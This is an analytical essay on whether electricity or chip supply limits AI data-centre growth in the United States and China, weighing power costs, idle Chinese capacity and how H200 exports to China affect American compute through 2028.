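Chips can be compared by the electricity they need for the same rated speed. Nvidia's specifications give its eight-chip H200 server a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis puts a current Nvidia rack at 120 to 140 kilowatts. With 72 chips in a rack, the higher figure comes to 1.94 kilowatts per chip. Cottier and Bye count each B300 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

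Patel adds 20% to 30% for cooling and electrical losses. The table's figures include 25% for these and are based on chips running at full power all year. China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, which therefore generated about 4,400.

| Chip | Chips needed | Site power (gigawatts) | Electricity per year (terawatt-hours) | Share of US generation | Share of Chinese generation |
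| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B300 | 400,000 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 0.19% | 0.08% |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 million | 1.6 | 14 | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| Ascend 910C | 1.3 million | 2.6 | 23 | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 million | 4.6 | 40 | 0.90% | 0.38% |

The figures for Huawei are less certain because they depend on Epoch AI's estimates of a site rather than a manufacturer's specification. The B300's advantage would be larger for work that can use its fast 4-bit arithmetic. An Epoch AI estimate from January, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), provides a rough check. It found that 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide needed over 10 gigawatts, or at least 0.67 kilowatts each, a little below the B300's 0.78 before cooling.

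China could easily generate enough electricity for its current computing power, even with inefficient chips. ServerNews reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including those it rents abroad. Supplying all of that with 950DTs would take 184 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.7% of the electricity China generates. Matching an American stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would take 7.5%, a large but possible share. China would also need 40 million 950DTs to do so, and Huawei is making about 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds in 2026.

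### Why American buyers pass over older chips

Energy efficiency matters little to a company that can buy as much electricity as it wants. Dylan Patel calculates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour, so electricity is only about 7% of the total. A B300 uses about 39% less power than an H100 for the same arithmetic, which saves about 4 cents an hour per H100-equivalent.

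It matters much more when a company has a fixed number of megawatts. With 100 megawatts of IT power, the company could run about 78,000 H200s (78,000 H100-equivalents) or 51,000 B300s (about 129,000 H100-equivalents). Filling the site with H200s would give it almost 40% less computing power, so it might turn them down even at a large discount. But an older building that can't cool a 140-kilowatt rack may still suit H200s.

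This makes it more likely that American cloud companies turned down Nvidia's unsold H200s in 2025 to save powered data-centre space for Blackwells. If so, selling those H200s to China did little harm to American buyers.

Newly made H200s are different, because they displace Blackwells that even a full data centre could use by removing older chips. Replacing H100s with B300s in the same 100 megawatts would add about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 39% of what the B300s provide. So a shortage of power probably wouldn't push u much below 0.4, as long as the building could take the newer racks. u would be higher if someone used the old chips elsewhere.

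### Whether the United States is short of power

According to ITIF, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that AI's biggest bottleneck was power rather than chips. In January 2026 Elon Musk predicted that "very soon, maybe even later this year" companies would make more chips than they could turn on, except in China, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. There is no sign of that yet, and in November Nvidia's customers still wanted more chips than it could supply.

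Dylan Patel thinks American companies can solve the problem by generating electricity on site, because they can afford to pay more for it. The cheapest option, an efficient combined-cycle gas plant, costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, but only three companies make the turbines and the waits are long. Converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries can cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt. An H100 needs about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, so the extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds $3,200 per chip, or about 7 cents an hour over five years, and less if the generator outlasts the chip. Patel has seen AI laboratories pay as much as $2.40 an hour to rent an H100.

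Colossus 2, for example, gets power from a former Duke Energy plant in Mississippi, and a second supplier could provide more than 1.1 gigawatts by 2027, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the record sites belong to some of the richest companies in the world, so they are weak evidence of how long others wait for power.

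Patel's argument is convincing about cost but less so about time. He expects on-site generation to supply about half of the capacity that data centres add by the end of the decade, and hundreds of gigawatts in total. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres worldwide by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Patel counts other sources besides gas, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. He also calls labour a "humongous constraint". Crusoe's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers, and at that rate, building 20 gigawatts a year would take more than 80,000. Patel expects companies to need fewer because factories, mostly in Asia, will assemble large sections of each data centre.

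The IEA is generally more cautious. Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and AI sites to account for three-quarters of the increase. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia and Texas far exceed what the grids there can support, and that the IEA doesn't expect companies to build them all.

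The AI share of that increase, about 386 terawatt-hours, would run only 18 million current Nvidia chips at full power. Nvidia is making 5.9 million in 2026 alone and expects revenue to grow by 75% the following year. Unless chips run well below full power, either the IEA's outlook is too low or Nvidia won't sell as many as it expects. The outlook reflects more than scarce electricity, because the IEA says shortages of packaging and memory are also holding data centres back.

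Making 500,000 new H200s for China in 2026 would mean making about 280,000 fewer B200s for American buyers. Those B200s would need around half a gigawatt of IT power. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts that year, so American companies would have needed only about 3% more than that. Nvidia's output for American buyers in 2026 needs less than 9 gigawatts, which leaves capacity for the chips that Google and Amazon design, although Patel also mentions delays at data centres belonging to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several smaller companies.

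TSMC's evidence supports this. According to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews, C.C. Wei said in October that the teams TSMC sent to check American data centres and their power supplies had returned with fairly positive reports, and that the cloud companies were well prepared. Wei had a reason to reassure investors, but TSMC could lose billions of dollars on new factories if he is wrong. His teams checked the large cloud companies, and smaller ones may be less ready.

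A reasonable estimate of u for 2026 is therefore 0.9 to 1. American buyers would lose about 574,000 H100-equivalents from the sale if u is 0.9 and 637,500 if it is 1, both more than the 500,000 that China could gain. Nadella could be right about Microsoft and Wei about the country as a whole, because chips that one company can't power can go to another.

### China's empty data centres

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that China has fully powered data centres standing empty, and there is good evidence of idle capacity. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that some data centres in western China use only 20% to 30% of their capacity. Local governments there subsidised construction to attract investment, but the sites lack fibre-optic connections, skilled staff and nearby customers. Many uses of AI need a quick answer, so companies prefer to run them near the eastern cities.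 The central government now wants every data centre to use at least 60% of its capacity, and has banned new large ones in cities where existing ones use less than half.

However, an empty data centre built for ordinary servers would need new cooling and electrical equipment before it could take H200s, because modern AI servers can need more than ten times as much power in the same space. One of the three zones at Horinger has nearly identical buildings to the other two but far fewer cooling towers, and Cottier and Bye doubt that it holds powerful AI chips.

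Beijing's rules are another obstacle to using imported chips in China. Regulators have told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a commentary by the investor Heffernan.

Even the data centres designed for AI have some spare capacity. Epoch AI uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the Horinger area. If a quarter of the site's 286 megawatts is free, it could power about 54,000 H200s. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would need the spare capacity of about 11 such sites. China's industry ministry counted 52 AI sites with more than 10,000 chips each at the end of June, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*. Finding enough capacity therefore seems possible, though the owners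 may not want to share it.

Some of the idle capacity already contains chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that only 10% to 30% of China's AI chips are working at any moment, based on conversations and common estimates. The rest are not all surplus, because they include chips in reserve, in transit or waiting between training runs. Small groups of different chips in remote provinces are also little use to a laboratory that needs thousands of identical ones in one place. That is probably why Chinese companies are paying three times the old price for H200 servers while other chips sit idle.

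### Where China's power is cheap and where it is short

Most of China's spare electricity is away from its data centres, which are mostly around eastern cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Al Jazeera in *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* that those cities have trouble supplying power and restrict new data centres. He added that China runs its grid mainly by province, which makes it harder to move electricity between regions.

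Wind and solar farms in western China sometimes have to cut their output by more than 30% because nobody can use it. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing sees data centres partly as a way to use this surplus. Training AI models suits these sites best because it can be done far from users. There is no sign of a national electricity shortage. According to The Daily Star, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects China's data centres to need 479 terawatt-hours in 2030, less than a tenth of the 5,500 it expects renewable sources to generate.

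The extra electricity that inefficient chips use therefore adds little to China's costs. Matching the computing power of one H100 takes two 950DTs, which cost about 500,000 yuan at recent prices. At 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a high price even in the east, the electricity to run them for a year costs about 17,200 yuan ($2,600), compared with 6,000 yuan for an H200. The difference is only about 2% of the 950DTs' purchase price each year. Since November 2025 China has also offered electricity subsidies of up to 50% to data centres that use Chinese chips, which would remove most of the difference.

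So Huang is right that electricity wouldn't stop China from making up for weaker chips by using more of them, but China would still have to get those chips.

### Whether chips or power run out first by 2028

Chips limit data centres more than electricity does in both countries in 2026, but by a much wider margin in China. Electricity could become the tighter limit in the United States by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. If new chips do twice as much work per watt by then, the chips made in 2028 will need about 2.2 times as much power as those made in 2026. If other chipmakers grow at the same rate, the United States would have to add about 43 gigawatts of IT power in 2028, up from 20 in 2026.

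Dylan Patel forecasts something close to this, with data centres growing from 3% or 4% of the American grid to 10% by 2028. On a grid of about one terawatt, that is an increase of 60 to 70 gigawatts. The IEA expects the whole world to add only about 120 gigawatts by 2030. Morgan Stanley, cited by Heffernan, estimates that American data centres will face a power shortfall of about 49 gigawatts by 2028, enough to run 20 million current Nvidia chips.

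The grid could supply much of this without new power stations, because it keeps spare capacity for a few hours of peak demand each year. Patel estimates that using batteries and generators during those hours could free as much as 20% of the grid, or 200 gigawatts, though he says the regulation isn't easy. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including power stations as well as data centres, are waiting for connections. It estimates that better equipment and more flexible rules could let grids take up to 1,600 gigawatts of them soon.

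Timing is the main reason for doubt. TSMC expects its new factories to increase output substantially in 2028 and 2029, but a transmission line started now might not be ready until 2030 or later. If chip production grows as planned and on-site generation falls short, American companies could have more chips than they can power by 2028. A reasonable range for u in that year is 0.6 to 1. At the lower end, a sale of 500,000 new H200s would deprive American buyers of about 380,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than China would gain.

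China is much less likely to run short of power by then. Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if those chips were no more efficient than the 950DT, they would need less than 5 gigawatts, while China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030.

If China imported chips in large numbers, suitable buildings could become the limit instead. McGuire calculates that China might buy 2.5 million of Nvidia's GB300s in a year if Washington applied its 50% formula to them. Those chips would need nearly 5 gigawatts of IT power, as much as 17 campuses with Horinger's cooling capacity could support. China could probably generate the electricity, but the buildings would take about two years to finish at Huawei's recent pace.
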